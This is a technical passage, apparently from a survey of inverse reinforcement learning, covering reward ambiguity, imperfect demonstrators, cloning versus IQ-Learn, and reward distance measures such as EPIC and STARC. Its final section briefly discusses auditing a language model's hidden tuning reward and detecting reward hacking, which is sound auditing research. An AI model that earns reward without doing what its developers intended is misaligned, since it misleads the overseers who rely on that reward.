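In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that trying to learn the expert's biases from the same log as the reward fails if the learner's only guide is a preference for simple explanations. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that there are always degenerate solutions that are simple and fit the behaviour, but don't solve the problem in any satisfactory way.

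The two-state log has several explanations of this sort:

- The expert cares only about the present, and the reward is log π.
- The expert cares about nothing, and waits 80 per cent of the time in A out of habit.
- The expert wants the opposite of what the usual analysis suggests, but always acts as though the reward had the opposite sign.

Each explanation reproduces the log exactly and takes little more space to write down than the policy. A realistic account, with particular goals and human weaknesses, would probably take longer. But someone who wanted to help the expert would do opposite things under the usual analysis and the third explanation.

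The theorem concerns a learner who infers both the reward and the biases from the same behaviour, so one reply is to learn them separately. For example, a researcher could watch people play a game with a known scoring rule, model their mistakes, and use that model to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a version in which the learner estimates the model of the expert and the reward in two steps, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group ran into significant practical difficulties.

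Another reply is to assume a model and improve it gradually, which the findings of Chan and colleagues support. Neither reply refutes the theorem, since both use information from outside the log, but they suggest that this information can be useful even when it is incomplete.

### Demonstrators of mixed quality

Many logs combine demonstrations from several imperfect experts. Fitting one softmax policy to the combined data treats common mistakes as preferences. If most drivers don't know about a shortcut, the recovered reward will penalize using it.

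*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids this by dropping the softmax model and returning to feasible sets. For each demonstrator k, the researcher specifies a bound εₖ on how far that person's average reward per step falls below the best possible. Rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs, which gives the bound a fixed scale. Each bound constrains the reward, and a linear programme can find the rewards that satisfy all the bounds.

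The original two-state expert shows how a bound on the shortfall works. Suppose waiting in A earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The best policy would spend 97.1 per cent of its discounted time waiting in A, and the expert spends 57.1 per cent, so the shortfall is 0.40. If only waiting in B earned the reward, the shortfall would be 0.79. A bound of 0.5 keeps the first reward function and excludes the second, while a bound of 0.3 excludes both.

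Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards, and it always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator visits enough unfamiliar state-action pairs and has a tight enough bound. The paper also gives two conditions, either of which ensures that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second is that their combined experience is broad enough to rule out each wrong reward, even if none of them is nearly optimal.

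The paper tests the second condition in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal. It measures how far the optimal policy falls short of the maximum under the recovered reward, so zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the paper's method. With a maximum-entropy method it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly every demonstrator walks past nearly every portal.

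A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researcher still has to choose the bounds. Bounds that are too tight exclude the true reward, while loose ones exclude very little. However tight they are, a constant reward satisfies them and makes every policy optimal. The method therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain, and it picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy the researcher believes is much worse. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance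 on held-out data.

*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) requires less information about each demonstrator. The researcher only sorts the demonstrations into levels of expertise, typically with very few at the top. SPRINQL extends IQ-Learn by matching a weighted mixture of the levels' occupancy measures, with more weight on the better levels. It also changes the penalty to pull the reward towards a reference reward instead of towards zero. This reference reward is higher for state-action pairs from better demonstrators.

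A policy that matched only the mixture would copy some of the mistakes. If an expert with a weight of 0.7 waits in A 80 per cent of the time, a novice with a weight of 0.3 waits there 40 per cent of the time, and both visit A equally often, the matching policy waits 68 per cent of the time. The reference reward is needed to move the policy back towards the expert. With the new penalty, IQ-Learn can no longer replace the search for a policy with a softmax, so Hoang and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective, which makes the replacement possible again.

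They report better imitation than earlier offline methods on all their benchmarks, and a high positive correlation between the recovered and true rewards. Some of that correlation probably comes from how the researcher sorted the demonstrators, because the reference reward already assigns higher values to the behaviour of better demonstrators, who by definition earn more of the true reward on average.

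A finer approach scores individual transitions instead of whole demonstrators. Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, give each recorded robot movement a confidence score based on whether it heads roughly straight for the target. They compare two ways of using the scores in IQ-Learn. The first gives doubtful transitions less weight, so a movement with a score of zero has no effect on the reward. The second gives doubtful transitions a negative reward, and in their tests this matched the demonstrators' intentions better. But their learner also tries actions in the environment, so it can learn what to do instead. With a fixed log, giving a clumsy movement a negative reward also assumes that the demonstrator disliked it, when it may only have been an accident.

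## Whether Q-learning methods imitate better than cloning

A method can imitate an expert well without recovering the expert's reward. Every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same policy, so a learner that picks the wrong one may still act exactly as the expert does. Imitation therefore has to be tested separately, by running the learned policy and measuring how far its score under the true reward falls short of the expert's. Researchers call this shortfall the regret.

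If the log were unlimited and covered every state, no Q-learning method could do better than cloning on this test. In the two-state example, cloning recovers the expert's policy exactly, while IQ-Learn's penalty makes its policy differ from the expert's. A Q-learning method can do better only when the log is small, when it misses states that the learner will reach, or when the learner can't represent the expert's policy.

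### How cloning errors compound

The usual argument against cloning is that its mistakes compound. A cloned driver who drifts slightly towards the kerb sees a view the expert never saw, has no demonstrations to copy, and may drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on regret grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task.

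The derivation is short. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the clone errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in states the expert would visit. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it earns nothing from then on, which loses H − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps gives

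regret ≤ ε (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε H(H + 1)/2

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 500 for a task of 1,000 steps. The learner could therefore lose half the total reward in the longer task. If it could always recover from a mistake after losing 1 unit of reward, the regret would be at most εH, which is 1 for the longer task.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction, gradually moving control from the expert to the learned policy. They tried this on a racing game and on Mario Bros. The method requires an expert who is still available, so it can't be used with only a fixed log of demonstrations.

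An inverse method could instead use knowledge of where actions lead to work out how to get back to the expert's states, without asking anyone. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem that lasts 100 steps. The expert's first action leads to a good state half the time and to a second state otherwise. From the second state, one action leads back to the good state, but the only demonstration never visits the second state. Over five random seeds, cloning scored an average of 54, while IQ-Learn and SQIL both scored 100.

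IQ-Learn and SQIL both interacted with the environment during training, so they could learn how to return to familiar states from unfamiliar ones. The recorded demonstrations contain no actions taken in the unfamiliar states, so a method trained only on those recordings can't observe where each action leads.

The offline version of IQ-Learn does not avoid this problem. A next state in which the expert never acted enters the loss only through its soft value V(s'). With a table of Q-values, the action probabilities in that state therefore do not affect the loss. If each recording stops when the two-state expert leaves A, IQ-Learn can set V(B), but its loss does not favour either waiting or moving in B. It has to extrapolate there, as cloning does.

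### IQ-Learn's benchmark scores

Garg and colleagues tested the methods offline on three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They gave each method between one and 15 expert trajectories and scored the resulting policy on 300 new episodes. They repeated everything with ten seeds. IQ-Learn clearly beat cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods on all three problems. With a single trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

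These logs had large gaps, because Garg and colleagues kept only every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth in LunarLander. Keeping every 20th step would reduce a 500-step trajectory to 25 transitions. Such gaps put cloning at a particular disadvantage, because IQ-Learn uses the next state recorded in each transition and cloning does not. In a complete trajectory, that next state is also the starting state of the following transition. After thinning, it usually appears nowhere else, so IQ-Learn trains on almost twice as many different states.

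Garg and colleagues also tested whether the next states matter. They trained on CartPole with one trajectory and set γ to zero, which removes the next states from the loss. The policy's score fell sharply as training went on, whereas with γ = 0.99 it stayed stable. So the next states helped in this test, but the test can't separate the value of knowing where actions lead from the value of seeing more states.

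The most widely quoted scores come from a different setting, in which the learner could practise in the environment. The next table shows average returns on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten expert trajectories. IQ-Learn and ValueDICE practised in the environment, but cloning did not.

| Robot | Cloning | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,399 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
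| Half-Cheetah | 2,701 | 4,840 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,730 | 4,384 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,272 | 4,507 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 2,057 | 2,001 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn needed very few demonstrations. With one trajectory instead of ten, it still scored 5,227 on Humanoid, where ValueDICE scored 645. Both methods had access to the environment, so that can't explain the gap between them, but IQ-Learn's more stable training probably explains part of it. The gap between IQ-Learn and cloning is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of a better algorithm and extra data.

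On Atari video games, where the learner sees only the screen, IQ-Learn used 20 demonstrations and again practised in the environment. It scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, 320 on Breakout against 376, and 3,025 on BeamRider against 4,295. On Qbert it beat the expert, with 12,940 against 11,496. Garg and colleagues report that its scores were three to seven times those of earlier imitation methods, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. They give no Atari scores for cloning, so these results are little evidence of whether IQ-Learn imitates better than cloning.

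### Regularised cloning and ValueDICE

The cloning scores in that table may also understate what cloning can do. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) re-examined the finding that ValueDICE beats cloning on simulated robots even when neither method can interact with the environment. They reproduced the original comparison with one complete expert trajectory and five seeds, then looked for the source of the advantage.

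Li and colleagues noticed that the cloned policy did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. ValueDICE's code included a penalty to prevent this, which keeps the rows of the network's weight matrices close to perpendicular. Without the penalty, ValueDICE performed poorly. Li and colleagues then trained the cloned policy with a small amount of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. With this change, cloning performed as well as ValueDICE and nearly matched the expert.

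They also ran ValueDICE with γ = 0, so that it could not use next states. On some tasks this version still beat unregularised cloning. The advantage in the original comparison therefore came mostly from regularisation.

This seems to conflict with the CartPole test, in which IQ-Learn did badly without next states. The difference may come from the data. Li and colleagues used a complete trajectory, where almost every next state is also the start of another recorded transition, so leaving out the next states loses very few states. Leaving them out of the thinned CartPole log loses nearly half.

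Li and colleagues also implemented cloning differently. The original comparison used a network that predicted both an average action and the spread around it, and they found that learning the spread with the same hidden layers badly hurt performance. Their own version predicted a single action and minimised the squared error. Trained on one trajectory, it nearly matched the expert, whereas Garg and colleagues' cloned policy reached only 38 per cent of the expert's return on Hopper after training on ten. The two groups used different experts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a weak baseline probably explains part of the gap in the MuJoCo table.

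Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the similarity between the two methods. An offline objective only involves states in the log, so matching the expert's occupancy measure gives the learner no guidance elsewhere. They prove this in two restricted cases, both with a finite number of states:

- If γ = 0, the cloned policy is one of the best solutions to ValueDICE's objective.
- If a method matches the expert's visits by their total absolute difference, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the log is one trajectory from an expert who never varies, the cloned policy is the only best solution. The proof assumes that the learner acts at random in states outside the log.

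ValueDICE with an ordinary discount factor is conjectured, but not proven, to reduce to behavioural cloning. A lower bound shows that no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. A method could still do better on particular problems, or perform better with the same data because it overfits less.

One trajectory was enough because, in these simulators, each action has an almost certain outcome and every episode starts in nearly the same position. A clone that copies each recorded action correctly stays on the recorded path and never reaches an unfamiliar state. Li and colleagues therefore consider these benchmarks too easy and ask for ones with random transitions and varied starting points.

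The result changed again when Li and colleagues kept only one transition in 20 from ten trajectories and let the methods interact with the environment. ValueDICE failed, while an earlier adversarial method, DAC, succeeded. Both methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. Unlike ValueDICE, DAC computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the values from diverging. On complete trajectories, ValueDICE behaved so much like cloning that this weakness did not appear, and interacting with the environment hardly changed its learning curves.

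### The horizon argument revised

The quadratic bound is less general than it looks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the log loss, −log π(a|s), and finds that regret often grows much more slowly with the horizon.

The main step is to count whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the learner chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the expert's. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere on a tenth of all trajectories has a 0.9^n chance of agreeing with all n recorded ones. With a million policies on the list, 168 recorded trajectories are enough to be 95 per cent sure that every policy that agrees with all of them disagrees with the expert on at most a tenth of all trajectories. This number doesn't depend on how many steps a trajectory has.

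The probability that the clone and the expert ever disagree is also the same whichever of them is in control, because their trajectories are identical until the first disagreement. A disagreement can lose at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the regret is at most a tenth of R. The older argument used the same data to bound the error at each step, then multiplied that bound by H.

Foster and colleagues extend the result to the log loss and to stochastic policies. Unlike the guarantee from the simple counting argument, the log-loss guarantee holds even when optimisation is imperfect. The next table shows how the number of trajectories needed for a fixed regret grows with the horizon when the expert is deterministic.

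| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | In proportion to H |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

The quadratic growth appears only in the last cell, where the learner must learn every step from scratch. Most neural networks use the same weights at every step, so they belong in the first column. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can beat the linear growth in that column for every list of policies, even if it knows the transitions and can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches.

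Foster and colleagues' experiments support this. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walker and an Atari game, scaling the rewards to keep the expert's total the same, and the regret hardly changed. In a third task, where a small language model had to close sets of brackets in the right order, the regret rose with sequence length. They attribute this rise to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the sequences get longer.

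The softmax expert does not meet one of the result's conditions, because its choices vary. For such an expert, the regret shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of trajectories. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of trajectories needed can again grow like H². It grows linearly in H if no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

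The other main condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This held in the experiments because the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, but it seldom holds for real demonstrators. A robot may have fewer joints or poorer vision than the person it copies. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and therefore needs to interact with the environment. Foster and colleagues also find that the extra factor of H can return when the policy class doesn't contain the expert, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

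Interaction sometimes helps even when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first choice follows a very complicated pattern, but any error is easy to correct at the second step. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, while one that can query the expert can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. They also cite earlier work in which learners that knew the transitions, or could try actions without consulting the expert, had better guarantees over long horizons than cloning. For a fixed log, this suggests that adding a second set of transitions from outside the expert's usual states would improve imitation more than changing the loss on the same data.

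### Fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example responses, is behavioural cloning with known transitions. A learner can work out each next state from the state and the action, so the next states in the log add no information. If IQ-Learn beats cloning in this setting without generating new text, the gain must come from regularisation.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compares inverse Q-learning with cloning on language models with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters. It weights IQ-Learn's squared-reward penalty by λ, so that setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty pushes the log-probability of each token towards the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which links predictions that cloning would fit separately.

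The most detailed results are for English-to-German translation, with 285 million training examples. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The last column uses the λ that did best on a separate development set.

| Weight on the model's own samples | Cloning (λ = 0) | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.34 | 34.63 |
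| 0.1 | 32.77 | 34.50 |
| 0.2 | 32.31 | 34.54 |

The penalty raised the score by about two points. The model's own samples enter the loss only through the penalty, so they have no effect when λ = 0. The differences of up to 0.46 within the cloning column therefore give a rough idea of the noise. Letting IQ-Learn train on its own samples did not improve the translations.

The gain depended little on the strength of the penalty. In training without the model's own samples, every λ from 0.05 to 1 beat cloning, with scores between 33.69 and 35.68. The cloned model was overfitting this dataset, and Wulfmeier and colleagues had to stop training early, so a modest penalty may have been enough to produce the gain, much as weight decay was for the robots.

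Results on news summarisation are more direct evidence of this. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained on small subsets of the data, the cloned model's scores fell as training continued, but IQ-Learn's did not. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning didn't prevent the decline. So the type of regularisation matters, and a penalty that links neighbouring tokens may suit text better than one that treats each token alone. Testing weight decay on the same task would be useful.

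Wulfmeier and colleagues also report small improvements on school mathematics problems, with larger gains for small datasets and for long responses. Overfitting could explain the larger gains for small datasets. The larger gains for long responses would be expected if errors compound, which is the explanation they suggest.

Generating text during training had a clearer effect on diversity than on quality. On the mathematics problems, it barely changed a small model's accuracy but made its answers considerably more diverse. It also slowed training. An update of that model took 189 milliseconds with cloning and 196 with offline IQ-Learn, and sampling new text added 443. For the largest model, an update took 1,031 milliseconds with cloning and 1,355 with offline IQ-Learn, and sampling added 1,823.

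Practice in the environment helps much more with robots than with text. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this by noting that a robot can step back onto its path after a mistake, but a model that has written a wrong word can't return to its earlier state. They tested this explanation in a small maze-like problem in which one action in ten went wrong. When the learner could return after a mistake, practice raised IQ-Learn's success rate by more than 11 per cent over the offline version. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

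When Wulfmeier and colleagues used the implied reward to score whole responses, the version of inverse Q-learning trained on its own samples did better than cloning. The rank correlation between its reward and standard quality measures reached 0.65 for summaries, and was 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. For the cloned model, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.04. This may be partly because cloning leaves the soft value of each prompt undetermined, which adds an arbitrary amount to each score when the responses answer different prompts.

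## Checking and interpreting a recovered reward

The recovered reward needs its own check, because a policy can imitate the expert well even if the reward is wrong. In a simulation we know the true reward, so researchers usually report how well the recovered reward correlates with it.

### The correlation of 0.99 on Hopper

The best-known correlation between recovered and true rewards is the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues report for IQ-Learn on Hopper. They trained on ten demonstrations and compared the total recovered reward for each episode with the total true reward. As in their other MuJoCo experiments, the learner also interacted with the simulator during training, so the figure is weak evidence about what IQ-Learn recovers from recorded demonstrations alone.

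Summing rewards over whole episodes also hides which steps earned the reward. On Hopper, the true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and a fall ends the episode. If the episodes differ mainly in length, any reward with a steady positive average per step will correlate well with the true one, even if it ignores forward movement. The results on other tasks are consistent with this. The correlation was 0.99 on CartPole, where the true total is the number of steps, but 0.86 on Half-Cheetah, where every episode has the same length. It was 0.92 on LunarLander and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, SQIL reached 0.72, although its training rewards only label where the data came from.

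Correlating rewards step by step creates the opposite problem, because equivalent rewards can look almost unrelated. Suppose the two-state expert's true reward for waiting is zero. With a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn's reward implies exactly the same policy as the true reward, but their correlation over the logged transitions is only 0.16. The correlation between log π and the true reward is 0.60.

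Episode totals can mislead in the same way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on its first and last states. If every episode starts in the same state and runs for a long time, that amount is nearly constant, so shaping barely affects the correlation between two rewards' episode totals. If the starting states vary, shaping can push the correlation close to 1 or −1. In their test with a point moving along a line, the episode totals of two equivalent rewards had a correlation of only about 0.37.

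They also built a wrong reward that passes the test. In a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal, their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Expert episodes never go near that spot, so the correlation between the two rewards on those episodes is almost exactly 1. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

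Training a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward is a harder test, and some rewards fail it even when the policy learned alongside them is good. When Gleave and colleagues ran adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in the same maze, the policy it produced during training scored −5.1, but a new policy trained on the finished reward scored −30.7. They suggest the reward was reasonable only on the transitions the original policy took.

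Retraining has limits too. It takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also hide an error. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks C above B, the learner will still choose A whenever it is available, so the error won't show.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

A better measure would give two rewards a distance of zero whenever they rank all policies in the same order. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't do this. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 can put it far from the original, even though the ranking stays the same. Reversing the sign of a tiny reward gives one that is close to the original but ranks the policies in the opposite order.

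Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC, which first removes shaping and then scale. For a reward that depends only on the state and action, the first step replaces r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − m(s) + γ m(s') − γ m

where m(s) is the average reward over actions in state s, and m is the average of m(s) over all states. Shaping cancels because it changes m(s) and r(s,a) together. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

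The averages in EPIC ignore where actions really lead. As a result, EPIC evaluates the reward on transitions that may be impossible, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that learned rewards are inaccurate so far from their training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the actual transitions instead. Their simplest version starts from any policy μ and replaces the reward with

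r(s,a) − V^μ(s) + γ E[V^μ(s')]

where V^μ(s) is the ordinary expected discounted reward of following μ from s, with no entropy term.

Take the two-state reward in which waiting earns zero, and let μ choose each action half the time. The average reward is −2.81 in A and 2.12 in B. After the first step, μ is equally likely to be in either state, so everything after that is worth 0.9 × (−3.47) = −3.12. This gives V^μ(A) = −5.93 and V^μ(B) = −1.00, and the adjusted rewards are

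A, wait: 0 + 5.93 − 0.9 × 5.93 = 0.59

A, move: −5.62 + 5.93 − 0.9 × 1.00 = −0.59

B, wait: 0 + 1.00 − 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.10

B, move: 4.23 + 1.00 − 0.9 × 5.93 = −0.10

Starting from log π gives V^μ(A) = −8.16 and V^μ(B) = −7.94, but the four adjusted rewards are the same. IQ-Learn's weak-penalty reward also leads to these four values. The plain-average normalisation gives them too, because this adjustment always makes the average reward under μ zero in every state. STARC compares two rewards by applying the same normalisation to both.

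The last step divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. Using the square root of the sum of squares for both size and distance, the division gives 0.70, −0.70, 0.12 and −0.12. If the expert instead plans with hard Q-values, the reward that explains the same log is −1.39 for moving from A and zero for everything else. Adjusting and dividing that reward gives 0.55, −0.55, 0.45 and −0.45. The distance between the two results is 0.51, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

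EPIC happens to give the same adjusted rewards in this example, because choosing evenly between waiting and moving leads to A and B equally often. In the variant where waiting can lead to either state, EPIC would give a positive distance between rewards that imply the same policy.

Both measures limit how much return can be lost by optimising a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of another is at most a constant times their EPIC distance. The constant is large if the chosen transitions rarely include those that the two optimal policies take. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments,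 the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC version above. Replacing the sums of squares with sums of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.87.

These distances are less reliable when estimated from samples. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards as 0.90, although it is exactly zero. Their estimates were 1.38 for two unrelated rewards and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the three pairs correctly, but 0.90 on its own would have suggested a serious error.

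The EPIC distance between two rewards also depends on the transitions used to compute it. On expert episodes, Mirage looked almost identical to the true reward, with a distance of 0.00005. When Gleave and colleagues mixed expert episodes with random exploration, the distance rose to 0.40. An offline learner with only expert data can't make this comparison.

STARC ignores the part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined. The log-probabilities of a perfect clone, used as a reward, therefore have a STARC distance of zero from the true reward of any softmax expert, whichever normalisation the true reward satisfies. A low distance confirms that the method estimated the policy well and applied the transitions correctly, but not that the anchor was right. Testing the anchor in a simulation requires comparing the recovered and true reward values directly, as van der Laan and colleagues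 did.

Outside simulations, there is usually no true reward to compare a recovered reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods recover, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be right. But rewards recovered from the same log may agree under EPIC or STARC only because the methods cloned the same policy.

### Statements that survive the ambiguity

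Researchers often want to describe the expert in words. Some descriptions hold for every reward that fits the demonstrations. The table compares four quantities under the three rewards from the two-state example.

| Quantity | log π | Waiting earns zero | Smallest squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-value of waiting in A, minus that of moving | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Value from A of always waiting, minus always moving | 9.52 | 9.52 | 9.52 |
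| Reward for moving from B | −0.69 | 4.23 | −0.56 |
| Expert's average reward in B, minus that in A | −0.19 | 3.24 | −0.51 |

We can say that the expert places a higher long-run value on waiting in A than on moving, and that always waiting is the better plan. We would need to justify a choice of normalisation before saying that the expert enjoys moving from B or that B is more rewarding than A.

The sign of a recovered reward depends on the missing soft values. For example, the reward for moving from B is positive exactly when V(B) exceeds 0.69 + 0.9 V(A). Anyone who says that the expert likes this move is therefore also making a claim about the expert's soft values at A and B.

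There is a simple test for any statement about a weighted sum of rewards. Let k(s,a) be the weights. Moving to another reward that fits, with shaping function c, changes the sum by

Σₓ c(x) [ Σₐ k(x,a) − γ Σₛ,ₐ k(s,a) P(x|s,a) ]

where x runs over the states. The sum is the same for every fitting reward exactly when the bracket is zero in each state. The total penalty for moving instead of waiting, added over A and B, passes. Its weights cancel within each state, and each state is the destination of one move and one wait, so those weights cancel too. The reward for moving from B fails, because its bracket for B is 1.

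### Mice and patients

Neuroscientists fit rewards to animals' behaviour to find out what drives it. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, allow for an animal's aims changing by dividing a recording into segments and fitting a separate reward to each. They found that sudden switches between rewards described mouse behaviour better than gradual change did.

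That finding is about when the animal's policy changes, so it doesn't depend on how the rewards are normalised. Interpreting the individual rewards is riskier. If the two-state expert switched to waiting in A only half the time, we could conclude that moving had gained 1.39 in long-run value relative to waiting, but we couldn't tell whether the expert now liked the move itself or liked being in B. A map of which places an animal finds rewarding would also need a normalisation. With a least-squares solver, the method of Kalweit and colleagues makes each state's rewards add up to zero, so no place on the resulting map can look more attractive on average than any other.

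The same distinction applies to treatment records. If physicians usually ventilate patients in a given situation, the log is evidence that they expect ventilation to turn out better than the alternatives, but not that they consider it harmless. They may think it harmful in itself but accept it because they expect it to help later.

Medicine may offer a better normalisation than most fields, because hospitals record outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests measuring rewards relative to standard care. If past records give the long-run value h(s) of standard care from each state, the average reward under standard care must be

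g(s) = h(s) − γ E[h(s')]

where the expectation assumes that standard care continues. In the two-state example, let "always wait" be standard care, worth 0 from A and −5 from B. Then g(A) = 0 and g(B) = −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5. These are the rewards for waiting in the earlier example with a parking fee, so moving earns −1.12 from A and −0.77 from B. With this normalisation, a statement about the sign of a reward rests on evidence, provided that the recorded outcomes are what physicians care about and that we can convert them into units of the expert's noise.

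### Reconstructing a language model's training objective

Developers often tune a language model with reinforcement learning on a reward that outsiders can't see. An auditor might try to recover that reward from the model's behaviour. *IR³* (2026), for example, uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended.

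If we treat a whole response as one action, the problem has a single step and the ambiguity is simpler. Developers usually penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original one. If β is the weight on that penalty and training reaches its optimum, then

log π_tuned(response | prompt) − log π_original(response | prompt) = reward/β − a constant for the prompt

An auditor who can compute a response's probability under both the fine-tuned model and the original model can calculate the reward without an inverse method. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities gives the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt. Watson and colleagues derive a reward from a cloned robot policy in the same way, with a prior policy in the role of the original model.

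Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked from sample texts instead of probabilities. They tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They treated the tuned model's responses as expert demonstrations and the original model's as poor ones. They trained a linear layer on top of the original model to score the expert responses higher, penalising wrongly ordered pairs more heavily.

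The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. When Joselowitz and colleagues used the smaller model's recovered reward for a new round of tuning, 6.2 per cent of responses were toxic, compared with 6.7 per cent after the original tuning and 12.4 per cent before any tuning. The larger model's results differed only slightly, with 22.3 per cent of responses toxic after tuning with a recovered reward, 22.2 per cent after the original tuning and 23.7 per cent before any tuning.

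These tests support the claim that the tuning favoured non-toxic text over toxic text. They are weaker evidence that the method recovered this particular classifier, since any decent toxicity classifier would separate the sentences. The demonstrations did matter, though, since the reward recovered from the smaller model was only 50 per cent accurate when the original tuning had gone badly.

Joselowitz and colleagues also interpret the size and sign of the rewards. The smaller model's reward averaged 11.1 for non-toxic sentences and 1.1 for toxic ones, and the larger model's averaged 7.1 and −18.6. The paper's text lists each pair in the opposite order, but its discussion makes clear which is which. They attribute the overlap between the smaller model's toxic and non-toxic scores to its positive rewards for toxic text. But subtracting 10 from every one of the smaller model's scores would make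 its toxic average negative without changing the overlap. The larger model separates the groups better because the gap between their averages is about 2.7 times the typical spread within a group, compared with about 1.9 times for the smaller model.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training and found eight that classified about equally well but had different magnitudes. Some mostly penalised toxic text, while others mostly rewarded clean text. They regard this variety as a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference. A simpler explanation is that the pairs don't determine the reward's zero point, so it shifted from round to round.

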